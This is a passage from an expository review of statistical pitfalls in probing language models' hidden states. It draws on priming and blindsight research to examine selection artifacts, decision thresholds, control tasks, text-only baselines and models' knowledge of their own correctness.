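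The type of stimulus may explain why Zerweck and colleagues found no such advantage. They suggested that simple visual features might influence a response quickly, while the meaning of a number requires more complex processing. Meyen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with coloured stimuli that found a clear advantage on a common scale.

Sánchez-Fuenzalida and colleagues acknowledge that inferring unconscious processing from an indirect advantage requires assuming that the direct task is at least as sensitive as the indirect task to whatever people consciously perceive. Some participants may see enough of the arrow to work out its direction but not use what they see. For example, a right-pointing arrow has more of its mass on the right, and some participants may not use that cue. Meyen and Franz, in *Better evidence for unconscious priming*, recommend combining an indirect advantage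 with a double dissociation, in which the two measures move in opposite directions.

The same assumption matters for language models. A forced-choice question may not bring out everything a model could express, because the wording is unfamiliar or the model has seen no examples of the task. If so, a probe that scores higher than the model's answers on a common scale might not score higher than the answers the model would give if asked differently. Showing the model worked examples first would serve the same purpose as the participants' practice.

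### Choosing the items that the output gets wrong

Researchers often look for hidden knowledge by testing how well a probe does on the questions that the model answered incorrectly. Choosing questions this way favours the probe. Researchers make a similar choice in priming studies when they discard everyone who did better than chance on the direct task and then look for priming in the rest.

Shanks (2016) explains in *Regressive research* why this creates an apparent dissociation. A test score combines a person's ability with luck. People with very low scores have, on average, been unlucky, and their bad luck does not carry over to a different test, so their scores on that test tend to be closer to the average. This is called regression to the mean. If both scores are expressed in standard deviations from their averages, the expected score on the second test is *r* times the score on the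 first, where *r* is the correlation between the tests.

Shanks simulated 200 participants whose awareness and priming both depended on a single underlying strength, each with its own random error. The simulation included no unconscious process, and a person with zero strength would on average have shown no priming. The average priming effect was 101 milliseconds. Among participants with awareness scores of zero or less, it was still 64 milliseconds.

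In the Psychonomic Society's *The theologian and the black cat in a dark room*, Richard Morey gives a simpler example. Suppose that people who can see a prime have a priming score of 10 and people who cannot see it score 0. If 10% of the people classified as unaware can see it, the "unaware" group will average 1. A significance test cannot remove this contamination, and a larger sample only makes the false effect clearer.

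Real data show the same pattern. In an earlier experiment by Smyth and Shanks, 40 people learned to find a target faster in displays that repeated. They later took a test in which they had to choose which quarter of each display had contained the target. In the first half of the test, 14 of them scored at or below chance (25%). In the second half, these 14 scored 8 percentage points higher on average, so their first-half scores had understated what they knew.

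The effect is easy to calculate for a probe. Suppose a probe and an output are each right on 700 of 1,000 items, and their errors are independent.

| | Output right | Output wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Probe right | 490 | 210 |
| Probe wrong | 210 | 90 |

The output makes 300 errors, and the probe is right on 210 of them. A paper could truthfully report that the probe recovers the correct answer in 70% of the model's errors. But the probe also makes 300 errors, and the output is right on 210 of those. The two are equally accurate, so the recovered answers are not evidence that the model represents more correct answers internally than it outputs.

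Even a less accurate probe would look impressive. If its accuracy were 60% and its errors were still independent of the output's, it would be right on 180 of the 300 questions the output gets wrong. If those were yes-or-no questions, a coin toss would be right on about 150 of them.

Researchers should therefore report both how often the probe is right when the output is wrong and how often the output is right when the probe is wrong. The 60% probe is right on 180 of the output's errors, while the output is right on 280 of the probe's 400 errors, so the output is more accurate overall. McNemar's test compares these two counts.

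As a second check, Shanks recommends using one measurement to select cases and another to assess them. Researchers could select the questions that a language model gets wrong in one wording and then ask them again in another. If the model's errors were independent across wordings, it would correct 210 of its 300 errors, as many as the probe did. Real errors are likely to be more consistent than that. Either way, the second answers are a fairer baseline for the probe than the original answers, which are all wrong because the researchers selected only questions that the model got wrong.

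Selecting items by the answer alone can also mislead. Lee, Berry and Shanks (2024), in *Kelley's Paradox and strength skewness in research on unconscious mental processes*, examine memory studies that compare old words people failed to recognise with new words they correctly rejected. People answered "new" in both cases, so many researchers assumed that the conscious memory signal was equally weak. Lee and colleagues show that the signal is usually stronger for the old words, because they come from a stronger distribution.

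The equivalent for a probe would be to test it only on statements that the model calls false. Suppose a single internal score determines the model's answers, with a *d*′ of 1 and a threshold midway between the mean scores of true and false statements. Among the rejected statements, the true ones still score higher on average. A probe that read this score would separate them from the false ones with an AUC of 0.66, even though the model has only one source of information.

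A similar problem arises if researchers select the items on which a model is least certain. In *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts*, Schmidt, Wolkersdorfer and colleagues (2026) examined trials on which people gave a stimulus the lowest visibility rating. People discriminated the stimuli correctly on 59.0% of those trials and 68.8% of all trials. Schmidt and colleagues argue that a low rating shows only that the evidence on that trial fell near the middle of the scale, which happens on some trials at any level of sensitivity.

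Suppose a model's logit margins have a *d*′ of 2, which makes its answers 84% correct at the best threshold. About 12% of the items will have margins within a quarter of a standard deviation of that threshold, and the model will be right on only 56% of them. An equally sensitive probe with independent errors would be right on 84% of the same items. On the 12% of items closest to the probe's threshold, the model would be right on 84% and the probe on 56%.

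## When the answer is lost at the decision threshold

Premise 3 holds that the output lacks the information the probe recovers. Answers at chance don't prove this, because the output scores may contain the information and a misplaced threshold may keep it out of the answers. Psychologists have argued for more than forty years about whether such a threshold explains blindsight.

### Patients who deny seeing

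Blindsight can follow damage to the primary visual cortex, where most visual signals enter the cortex. Patients say they see nothing in part of their visual field, but if researchers make them guess, they can often tell where an object appeared or which way it moved. The best-studied patient, GY, lost nearly all of this area on the left side of his brain after a traffic accident at age eight. He has said that he lost all vision to his right and, as a boy, used to walk into lamp-posts. Yet in some experiments he judged the direction of movement on that side almost perfectly.

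In *Is blindsight an effect of scattered light, spared cortex, and near-threshold vision?*, Campion, Latto and Smith (1983) suggested that blindsight patients simply have poor vision. To answer "yes, I saw something", a person needs a signal that exceeds a decision threshold, or criterion. In a common forced-choice test, a light appears in one of two intervals, and the person can pick the interval with the stronger signal, even if that signal is below the threshold. They concluded that blindsight was "no more than the effect of using different decision criteria with degraded vision".

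Suppose a light raises a patient's signal by two standard deviations (*d*′ = 2), and the patient's criterion is two standard deviations above the midpoint between "light" and "no light". The patient will report a light on only 16% of trials with a light, and almost never on trials without one. In the two-interval test, the same patient will be right 92% of the time, which is the AUC for a *d*′ of 2.

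A person's report of seeing nothing is therefore poor evidence that they had no information. Schmidt (2015), in *Invisible Stimuli, Implicit Thresholds*, points out that with a more lenient criterion, the person might have correctly answered "yes" based on the same sensory evidence.

Azzopardi and Cowey (1997), in *Is blindsight like normal, near-threshold vision?*, tested whether the criterion explained everything. They measured GY's sensitivity to the same stimulus in both kinds of test, using a method that does not depend on the criterion. He was significantly more sensitive in forced choice, but people with normal vision were not. A year later, in *Blindsight and visual awareness*, they found that the result depended on the stimulus. A difference in criterion could account for GY's denials when the targets moved, because he was then equally sensitive in both tests, but not when they were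 static.

Yoshida and Isa (2015), in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, found a similar gap in two monkeys with damage to the primary visual cortex on one side. When a target always appeared in one of two places, the monkeys looked to the correct place more than 92% of the time. From this, Yoshida and Isa predicted that the monkeys would look at the target on about 88% and 85% of trials if they could also choose not to respond. The actual rates were 51% and 58%. Faint targets on the healthy side produced no such gap. A strict criterion can't explain the gap, because the monkeys were biased towards responding on the affected side.

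The philosopher Ian Phillips still defends the criterion account. In *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (2021), he notes that GY's criterion was about 2 in the yes-or-no test and about 0 in forced choice. He explains the results for static targets with a suggestion Azzopardi and Cowey made in 2001. If GY's criterion varied from trial to trial, it would add noise to his yes-or-no answers but not to his forced-choice answers, so the yes-or-no test would make him look less sensitive than he was.

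In *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, Michel and Lau ask why the criterion would vary for static targets but not for moving ones. They suggest that GY may have had no conscious experience of the static targets to help him keep it steady. They also cite an experiment that used weaker stimuli on GY's healthy side so that he performed equally well on both sides. He reported awareness on 43% of healthy-side trials and 3% of blind-side trials. Phillips replies that the two sides may look so different to GY that he uses a different criterion for each.

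The dispute is hard to settle because nobody can observe a patient's signal or criterion directly. When a language model is given a forced choice, researchers can record the logit margin on every question, and they know the threshold is zero.

### Label bias in prompted classification

Misplaced thresholds were a known problem in language models well before researchers connected them with probes. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 four labelled examples and asked it to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Changing only the order of the examples could move its accuracy from 54% to 93%.

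With one prompt, GPT-3 gave "Positive" a high probability for most reviews, so with the usual threshold of 50% it also labelled many negative reviews positive. With a threshold of 68%, it would have been right 94% of the time. Zhao and colleagues traced such shifts in probability to GPT-3's tendency to favour answers that were frequent in the prompt, answers near the end of the prompt, and words that were common in its training text.

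They estimated the shift without labelled data by replacing the review with "N/A". A neutral model should give "Positive" and "Negative" equal probability for this input, but in one case GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%. They then rescaled the probabilities so that the two labels were equally likely for "N/A". This raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points.

The method was less dependable on other models. Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, tested ten models on 279 classification tasks and found that the models generally did well on some answers and badly on others. On the Llama-2 models, the "N/A" correction helped little or not at all, and it made the bias considerably worse in the versions trained to follow instructions. Eight worked examples reduced the unevenness between answers by about a third or more, but further examples hardly helped.

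A tendency to say "yes" can also have several sources. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) points out that a yes-or-no question combines the verdict, the answer word and that word's position in the list of options. The study varied these three independently across 1.35 million trials with ten frontier models. It found biases throughout, and their sources differed between models.

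### A model that always answered YES

Villuri and colleagues measured how much of a probe's advantage such a bias could explain. They took 30 logical proofs, each written in 20 subject areas, and paired every set of premises with its true conclusion and a false one. The false conclusion differed by a single edit, which in 527 of the 600 cases reversed a statement's polarity, for example by adding "not". They asked the model whether each conclusion followed, and it had to answer YES or NO.

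The model that answered YES on all 1,200 trials was Qwen3-0.6B, an open model with about 600 million parameters. It also answered YES on another 503 false conclusions generated by fixed rules. Reversing the order of the options made no difference.

The probe did far better. Trained on 29 of the proof structures and tested on the remaining one, in rotation, it had an AUC of 0.964 and was 89.8% accurate. But the logit margin, which needs no training, had an AUC of 0.887, so most of the information had reached the last number the model computes before it chooses between the two words.

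The model's margins were generally higher for true conclusions than for false ones, but all 1,200 were positive, so it always answered YES. The average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. If margins with that average were normally distributed, only about two in a million would be negative.

Villuri and colleagues then chose a new threshold, again using 29 structures and testing on the thirtieth. Accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.0%. The fitted threshold was a margin of about 2.93, so the answer was YES only when the model's probability for YES was at least about 19 times its probability for NO.

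The conversion formula shows that adjusting the threshold could hardly have raised accuracy any further. The margin's AUC of 0.887 corresponds to a *d*′ of about 1.71 and a best possible accuracy of about 80%. The same formula predicts 90% for the probe, very close to its actual score. So about 31 points of the probe's 40-point lead over the model's answers came from the threshold, and about 9 came from information that the margin lacked.

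Using the median margin as the threshold also gave 81.0%, without any labelled examples. However, this requires knowing that half of the conclusions are true and having a whole set of margins, and neither is available when a model answers one question at a time. Zhao and colleagues' content-free method reached only 55.9%, because different placeholders gave very different estimates of the bias.

Four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect as a fitted threshold. The average margin fell from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, and accuracy rose to 81.9%. The examples also changed the order of some margins, since the correlation between the rankings with and without them was 0.79, but the AUC barely changed, from 0.880 to 0.893 on the 1,120 trials in this comparison. Villuri and colleagues conclude that the examples mainly recentred the margins.

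Letting the model reason at length before answering raised accuracy to 90.2%. No threshold on the original margins could have reached that accuracy, so the extra reasoning probably added information.

### Other prompts and larger models

If the threshold is responsible, accuracy should change whenever a different prompt moves the margins. Villuri and colleagues tried three phrasings, four pairs of answer labels and two orders of the options on five models. In the 90 of these 120 combinations that used meaningful words such as YES and NO as labels, accuracy was lower the further the average margin was from zero, with a rank correlation of −0.93. Accuracy was at chance when the average margin was more than about two standard deviations from zero.

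Some of this follows from arithmetic, because if nearly all the margins are on one side of zero, nearly all the answers are the same, and about half of them will be wrong on a balanced test. The prompts had much less effect on the order of the margins, which is more informative. Within each model, the AUC varied two to eight times less than accuracy did.

The two ranges are not directly comparable because AUCs near 1 have little room to vary. For Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, accuracy ranged from 87% to 92% and AUC from 0.954 to 0.968. Those AUCs correspond to accuracies of about 88% to 90%, so AUC, which depends on the order of the margins, still varied less than accuracy.

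A threshold fitted to one prompt did not always work well for another. Accuracy was 77% to 83% when the two prompts shifted the margins by similar amounts, but 63% to 75% when the shifts differed by two standard deviations.

Larger Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, had little trouble with the threshold.

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free-text accuracy | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
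| Forced-choice accuracy | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Forced-choice accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUC of the logit margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The 8B model did worse than the 4B model in free text because 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither YES nor NO. Restricting it to those two words was enough to fix this, since it scored 94.3% under forced choice with the threshold at zero. The rise from 84.8% to 94.2%, which Villuri and colleagues describe as a repair by calibration, therefore didn't require calibration. Comparing a probe only with the free-text answers would have overestimated how much the 8B model was failing to express.

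The 0.6B model already had the bias before the later training that turns a model into an assistant, so that training did not cause it. Its margins averaged 2.6 standard deviations above zero at that stage, while those of the 4B model were almost centred. The same model could answer YES to everything or NO to everything, depending on the wording.

### When the scores run backwards

The remaining 30 combinations used arbitrary labels, such as "B" for a conclusion that follows and "A" for one that does not. With one order of the options, the 4B model's margins had an AUC of 0.03, because conclusions that did not follow nearly always scored higher than those that did. A threshold cannot correct this reversal, and accuracy was about 50% even after fitting one. The margins were still almost perfectly informative, since swapping the two labels would have given an AUC of 0.97.

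Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found reversed scores in a more natural task. Six open models and their post-trained versions judged whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Probes separated the two kinds well, but the models' answers often ranked human texts as more artificial than AI ones. Laubrock argues that a general preference for answering "human" could not cause this reversal, because it would shift every score by the same amount.

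Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news texts to a model's fine-tuning data. The model's answers then improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries but reversed on chat messages.

### Three diagnoses

Villuri and colleagues propose measuring the AUC of both the logit margin and a probe when a model's answers are uninformative. They distinguish three conditions and predict what would help in each.

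| Diagnosis | Logit margin | Probe | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | Informative | Informative | A new threshold or worked examples |
| Misalignment | Near chance | Informative | Only access to the internal states |
| Absence | Near chance | Near chance | Nothing |

In misalignment, the model represents the verdict, but the vector that turns its final hidden state into a margin points in the wrong direction to pick it up. Only this diagnosis supports premise 3. Miscalibration contradicts the premise because the output scores contain the verdict. In a case of absence, there is no probe success to explain.

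The categories are less distinct in practice. For the 0.6B model on the logic task, true and false conclusions were 1.72 standard deviations apart along the margin's direction and 2.28 along the probe's, so the errors came mainly from miscalibration and partly from misalignment. Reversed margins fit none of the three descriptions, because they are informative but moving the threshold does not help.

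Failing to find information also doesn't prove its absence, since a linear probe could miss information that a more flexible classifier would detect. The prediction that nothing would help can apply only to information the model has already computed, because more reasoning might still produce the answer.

### The maze task

A probe on the logic task could do fairly well without any logic, because some false conclusions sound implausible by themselves. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, a probe still had an AUC of 0.817, but only 0.592 on false conclusions that swapped the roles of two things in the sentence. With the premises restored, the AUC for those conclusions was 0.915, so the model's states did reflect the relation between premises and conclusion.

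They designed a second task to exclude such clues. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and makes a series of moves, such as three units left and two units up. The model must judge whether a stated final position is correct. Every false position is the true endpoint of another path of the same length, so the position alone doesn't indicate whether it is correct. A probe given only the position scored exactly 0.500.

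The 0.6B model again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.538 and the probe had an AUC of 0.581, which correspond to accuracies of about 53% and 56%. Villuri and colleagues classify this as absence. The result also shows that their method does not find a hidden verdict every time a model fails.

On paths of two or three moves, the margin reached 0.587 and the probe 0.704. By the conversion formula, a better threshold would raise the model's accuracy only to about 56%, while the probe could reach 65%. In the logic task, the output scores seem to contain most of what a probe can find, but here they contained less than half of it, measured in *d*′. These short paths are the study's best evidence for information that the output lacks, although neither score is very accurate.

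A 1.7B model solved more of the maze task, and its problem was mostly the decision threshold. It answered 52.5% of the questions correctly, but its margins had an AUC of 0.799, and a fitted threshold raised its accuracy to 70.9%.

### What the threshold does not explain

Even in the larger models, the probe slightly outperformed the margin on the logic task. Its AUC was higher by 0.010 at 4B (95% confidence interval 0.001 to 0.019) and by 0.008 at 8B, where the lower end of the interval was barely above zero. Both intervals account for the similarity of trials that share a proof structure.

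Villuri and colleagues also report that the probe gave the correct verdict on 52 (63.4%) of the 82 questions that the 4B model got wrong. Looking only at the model's errors favours the probe, but from their other figures we can calculate that the model was right on about 30 of the 60 questions that the probe got wrong. McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.015 for the difference between 52 and 30, though it treats the trials as independent and they come from only 30 structures.

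Laubrock describes a larger gap between probes and answers on statements with and without negation. Probes identified the true statements almost perfectly in every model, but several base models, those without post-training, did not use this information in their answers. Post-training corrected the answers. But on judgments of authorship, it lowered the sensitivity of the answers by an average of 0.34 in *d*′.

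Villuri and colleagues used artificial tasks in English and models with no more than 8 billion parameters. Much larger models may have different problems, particularly in open-ended writing, where there is no single margin to examine. The researchers also found that in written answers, simple features of the text could match or beat a probe.

They also subtracted a number from the model's margins afterwards instead of changing the threshold inside the model. Their result shows that the margins were informative, but not what shifted them. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, come closer to a causal test. They asked 44 open models whether using a tool made sense in a situation, such as running a humidifier in a very dry or a dangerously wet room. Most of the models whose criterion they could estimate well answered YES too rarely, unlike the 0.6B model on the logic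 task.

Dong and colleagues then added a fixed direction to the models' hidden states, which made the models more likely to answer YES. They also trained four models to imitate their own altered copies, which built the change into the weights. The criterion moved, but sensitivity did not change significantly. A random direction of the same size did not have this effect. As the threshold account predicts, accuracy improved in models that had acted too rarely and declined in those that had acted too often.

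Even if sensitivity did stay the same, Sternberg's criterion for separate mechanisms would also require a way to change sensitivity without moving the threshold. Dong and colleagues trained models on the correct answers, which raised sensitivity but also moved the threshold.

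## What a successful probe says about the model

On the short maze paths, a probe found information about the right answer that the model's output scores lacked. Premise 4 holds that a probe succeeds in such cases because of something the model itself computed. Researchers draw at least four different conclusions from a successful probe:

1. A classifier can decode the label from the model's hidden states.
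2. The model computed the label, instead of passing on words from which the probe could infer it.
3. The model represents the label as truth, and not as something that often accompanies truth, such as popular belief.
4. The model uses this representation when it produces an answer.

Suppose researchers write 1,000 sums of two even numbers, such as 24 + 38 = 62, and make half of them false by adding 1 to the total. Every true sum then ends in an even digit and every false one in an odd digit. The hidden state at the end of the sum will almost certainly reflect the last digit, so a probe could label every sum correctly even if the model had never learned to add. The probe would be decoding a label that the model had not computed, represented as truth or used. The same probe would label false sums as true if they were wrong by 2 instead of 1.

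Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, give an analogy for a probe that finds real information without finding a belief. A man forecasts share prices by asking his uncle, who is always wrong, and predicting the opposite. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but the uncle neither believes them nor acts on them. Levinstein and Herrmann adopt three conditions from a paper by Harding. For a pattern of activity to represent a property, it must carry information about the property, the system must use that information, and the pattern must be capable of being wrong.

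Some papers conclude that a model computes a property just because a probe can decode it. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which classifiers predicted the truth of statements best from a small model's middle layers, and concludes that "the model is determining the truth of a statement" by that stage. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, reports probe AUCs of 0.904 to 1.000 on four sets of true and false material, while detectors that compare several sampled answers scored below 0.55. None of the four methods compared was a classifier that used only the text, so the result doesn't show how well the wording alone predicts the labels.

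### When the probe learns the task

A powerful probe may do most of the computation itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a hidden state preserves the whole input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it.

Their remedy is a control task. They studied probes that identified each word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. For the control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and used the same one wherever the word occurred. ELMo could not have computed these random tags, so a probe could predict them only by memorising each word's tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

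| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes predict the real tags equally well, but the large network could memorise nearly everything. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make individual words easier to identify.

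Later papers questioned the selectivity measure. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the language model had random weights, so this accuracy depends on the hidden states as well as on the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposed measuring how compactly a probe can encode the labels given the hidden states. A probe that needs a lot of data or a complicated rule then gets a worse score, and researchers don't have to tune the probe for selectivity.

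A control task has to match the shortcut researchers are worried about. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* predict whether a state taken from a chain of reasoning will let the model recover the right answer. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well by detecting only a state's position in the chain. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. A probe trained on the shuffled labels can learn each position's success rate but nothing else. The probes trained on the real labels beat this control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 in AUC for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.263 for Qwen2.5-7B.

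Selectivity can reveal that a probe has memorised its labels, but not that it relies on a clue in the text. The probe on even sums would be highly selective, because it would be right every time on the real labels but only about half the time on new sums if each sum had a random label. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still teaches that high selectivity shows that the hidden states "genuinely" encode the property.

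Researchers can also repeat the experiment on a model with random weights, as Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, using statements about animals. Four kinds of probe had AUCs of 1.0 on the trained Llama-3.1-8B and between 0.50 and 0.58 on the randomised one. The probes' success therefore depended on something the model had learned. However, training teaches a model to represent topic, style and plausibility as well as truth.

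### When the text gives the answer away

Researchers can test how much the wording reveals by training a classifier on the same labels but giving it only the text. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used probes to predict which capabilities a user's request calls for. On Llama 3.1 8B, the probe got the whole label right for 94.0% of requests. A classifier based on single words reached 83.3%, and one based on short sequences of words reached 86.0%, so the text alone was enough for most of the probe's success.

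The paper also tested 220 requests with misleading wording. The probe's accuracy fell to 60.5%, but the best text-only classifier reached only 38.6%. The probe's lead over the text-only classifiers grew from 8 points to 22, which is better evidence that the hidden states contain more than simple features of the wording.

*Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) found that prompt length alone predicted better than chance whether a model would write a correct program. The paper therefore subtracted the part of each number in the hidden state that a linear function of length could predict, and compared the resulting probe with a classifier that used only length. This adjustment would miss a nonlinear effect of length, such as a model doing worst on prompts of medium length.

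### Many examples for the probe, few for the model

*Structured but Silent* also shows how unequal a comparison between a probe and a model can be. Given four worked examples in its prompt, Llama labelled 68.0% of the requests correctly, 26 points below the probe. But the classifier based on word sequences also beat Llama, by 18 points, without access to its hidden states.

The researchers devised the labeling scheme. The probe can learn it from a whole training set, but the prompted model has to work it out from the instructions and four examples, so most of the probe's lead could come from its extra training.

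In Villuri and colleagues' logic experiment, each probe was trained on 1,160 labelled trials, while the model that always answered YES was given none. A fairer comparison would give the probe and the model the same labels, for instance by fine-tuning the model on the probe's training set, much as Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL.

### Written answers and keyword labels

Villuri and colleagues designed their yes-or-no task after finding problems with a more common kind of experiment, in which a model writes an answer and a probe predicts whether it is correct. They had models write the conclusions of the logical proofs, then compared the hidden-state probes with a classifier that used ten features of the visible answer, such as its length, its format and whether it looked complete.

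The table gives the AUCs on material unlike the training data. The last two rows are for the 4B model, with labels from two AI judges that agreed on at least 99% of the answers.

| How the answers were graded | Ten surface features | Hidden-state probe |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 0.870 | 0.856 |
| Judges, strict standard | 0.947 | 0.818 |
| Judges, lenient standard | 0.970 | 0.837 |

Combining the surface features with the hidden states did not improve the predictions. This is because these models often wrote fragments or half a conclusion when they failed, so a reader could spot many wrong answers without knowing any logic.

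Longer answers were also more likely to pass the keyword grading, which counted an answer as correct if it shared enough words with the reference answer. Any hidden state that reflects the answer's length will therefore seem to contain information about correctness. Testing on new subjects doesn't expose the error, because longer answers tend to contain more of the expected words on any subject. When the judges replaced the keywords, the share of answers graded as strictly correct fell from 15.7% to 5.5%, so at least 65% of the answers that had passed the keyword test were wrong by the judges' standard.

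A probe applied before the model writes anything can't use clues from the answer, but it can still predict success from the difficulty of the question. Four measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, predicted success on new material better than any hidden-state probe did.

The probe's success in this experiment is no evidence that the hidden states contain a judgment about correctness, because anyone who reads the answer can make a better prediction. But these results don't show that the states lacked such a judgment. The states probably reflect length and completeness too, and a probe with thousands of weights may need far more data than a classifier with ten to use that information well.

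### Predicting one model's success from another's states

When a probe predicts whether a model will answer correctly, the label it predicts depends on both the question and the model. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) separate information about the question, which any competent reader could have, from information about the model, such as whether it has stored the relevant fact. They found several shortcuts in popular datasets. The only accepted answer to a question about Daniel Bernoulli's field is "physics", so other correct answers count as errors. Two-choice questions are easier to guess than open ones. A model may also be much better at some subjects than at others.

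Suppose a model answers 80% of science questions and 30% of history questions correctly, and a test has equal numbers of each. A probe that detected only the subject would have an AUC of 0.75, although it could not predict which science questions the model would get wrong.

Seo and colleagues estimate how well the question-side information predicts success and subtract this from the probe's total score. The subtraction assumes that the two kinds of information contribute separately to the score, but they may overlap. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) instead trained a language model to predict the successes of many models. It predicted the other models' successes as accurately as its own.

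In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's hidden states contain private information about its own success. They trained probes to predict whether a target model would answer a question correctly, using either the target's own states or the states of another model that had read the same question. If the target has private information, its own states should give better predictions.

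The main targets were Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each also served as an outside source for the other two, as did a model built only to turn text into vectors. The questions came from three factual datasets (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two mathematical ones (MATH and GSM1K). The researchers recorded the hidden state at the end of each question in every fifth layer, trained a logistic regression on each layer's states and averaged the AUCs.

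On the full test sets, a model's own states had no clear advantage over other models' states. Gemma's own states were slightly better at predicting its factual answers, but they were also usually the best outside source for predicting the other models' answers, so they may be more informative in general. In mathematics, no model's own states had an advantage.

Much of the information the probes used was about the subject of the question. When Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its names and nouns, the probes kept between 54% and 76% of their above-chance AUC on the factual datasets and MATH. The probes fell to chance on GSM1K, a set of school-level word problems.

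### Where the models disagree

Llama and Gemma were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones, so a sign that Llama would succeed was also a good sign that Gemma would. Ashuach and colleagues suspected that this agreement masked private information, so they tested the same probes, without retraining, on only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

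The target's own states now did better in all nine factual comparisons, and every difference was significant. The table comes from a later version of the analysis, which added a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, as another outside source. It lists the AUC from the target's own states minus the best outside AUC. Seven of the nine factual differences were still significant.

| Target model | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MATH |
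|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.023 | 0.034 | 0.025 | −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.032 | 0.018 | 0.020 | −0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.016 | 0.015 | 0.015 | −0.004 |

Ashuach and colleagues summarise the factual advantage as about 5%, meaning that using the target's own states closed about 5% of the gap between the best outside AUC and a perfect score of 1. For Gemma on TriviaQA, they closed 6.8% of the gap, which raised the AUC by 0.034, from about 0.50 to about 0.53. By the conversion formula, that is equivalent to raising accuracy from 50% to about 52%. On the questions where the models disagreed, even a model's own states barely predicted whether its answer would be right.

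Averaging over layers understates how large the advantage can be, because it was close to zero in early layers and became reliably positive from about layer 10 to 15 onwards. Ashuach and colleagues consider this pattern consistent with the model retrieving facts from memory. With the best layer for each source, the factual differences ranged from 0.030 to 0.081.

Testing only on questions where exactly one model is right also puts the other model's states at a disadvantage. Suppose Llama's states indicate that Llama is likely to succeed. A probe trained on all the questions treats this as a sign that Gemma will succeed too, but on the test questions it is a sign that Gemma will fail. Some of the advantage of Gemma's own states may come from this reversal. That advantage would still be evidence of model-specific information, because the reversal can happen only if Llama's states predict Llama's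 success better than they predict Gemma's. But the size of the advantage does not measure how much Gemma's states reveal about Gemma.

### Facts against mathematics

Ashuach and colleagues conclude that models have private knowledge of their own correctness on factual questions but not in mathematics. They tested each combination of model and dataset separately and did not test whether the advantage was larger for factual questions than for mathematics. Their comparison therefore has the same form as the error that Nieuwenhuis and colleagues found in neuroscience papers.

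The contrast may still be real. The differences on MATH are all slightly negative, so they aren't a positive effect that narrowly missed significance. MATH also had 2,519 to 2,967 disagreements for each pair of models, more than any factual dataset. GSM1K is less informative because it had only 142 to 216. An AUC based on so few questions has a standard error of about 0.04, which is larger than any factual advantage in the table.

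An interaction test could resample the questions to measure how much the difference between the factual and mathematical advantages varies. This would answer the question for these datasets, but a claim about facts and mathematics in general is supported by only five datasets. If the type of question made no difference, the three factual datasets would have the three largest advantages by chance one time in ten.

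The models also had at most 32 tokens for a factual answer but up to 2,048 for a mathematical one, which left room for written reasoning. The probes read the hidden state at the end of the question, before any of this reasoning, so the model's success in mathematics may have depended on steps it had not yet taken. Testing mathematical questions that the model had to answer immediately would help separate the two explanations.

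### Truth, or something that accompanies it

A probe can also detect something that the model did compute but that isn't truth. Labels don't prevent this, because a probe learns whatever predicts them. In 2022, Burns and colleagues proposed a method that uses no labels, called contrast-consistent search (CCS). It takes pairs such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No" and trains a probe to give them probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ that add up to 1, with one of them close to 0. For each pair, training minimises

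(*p*⁺ + *p*⁻ − 1)² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

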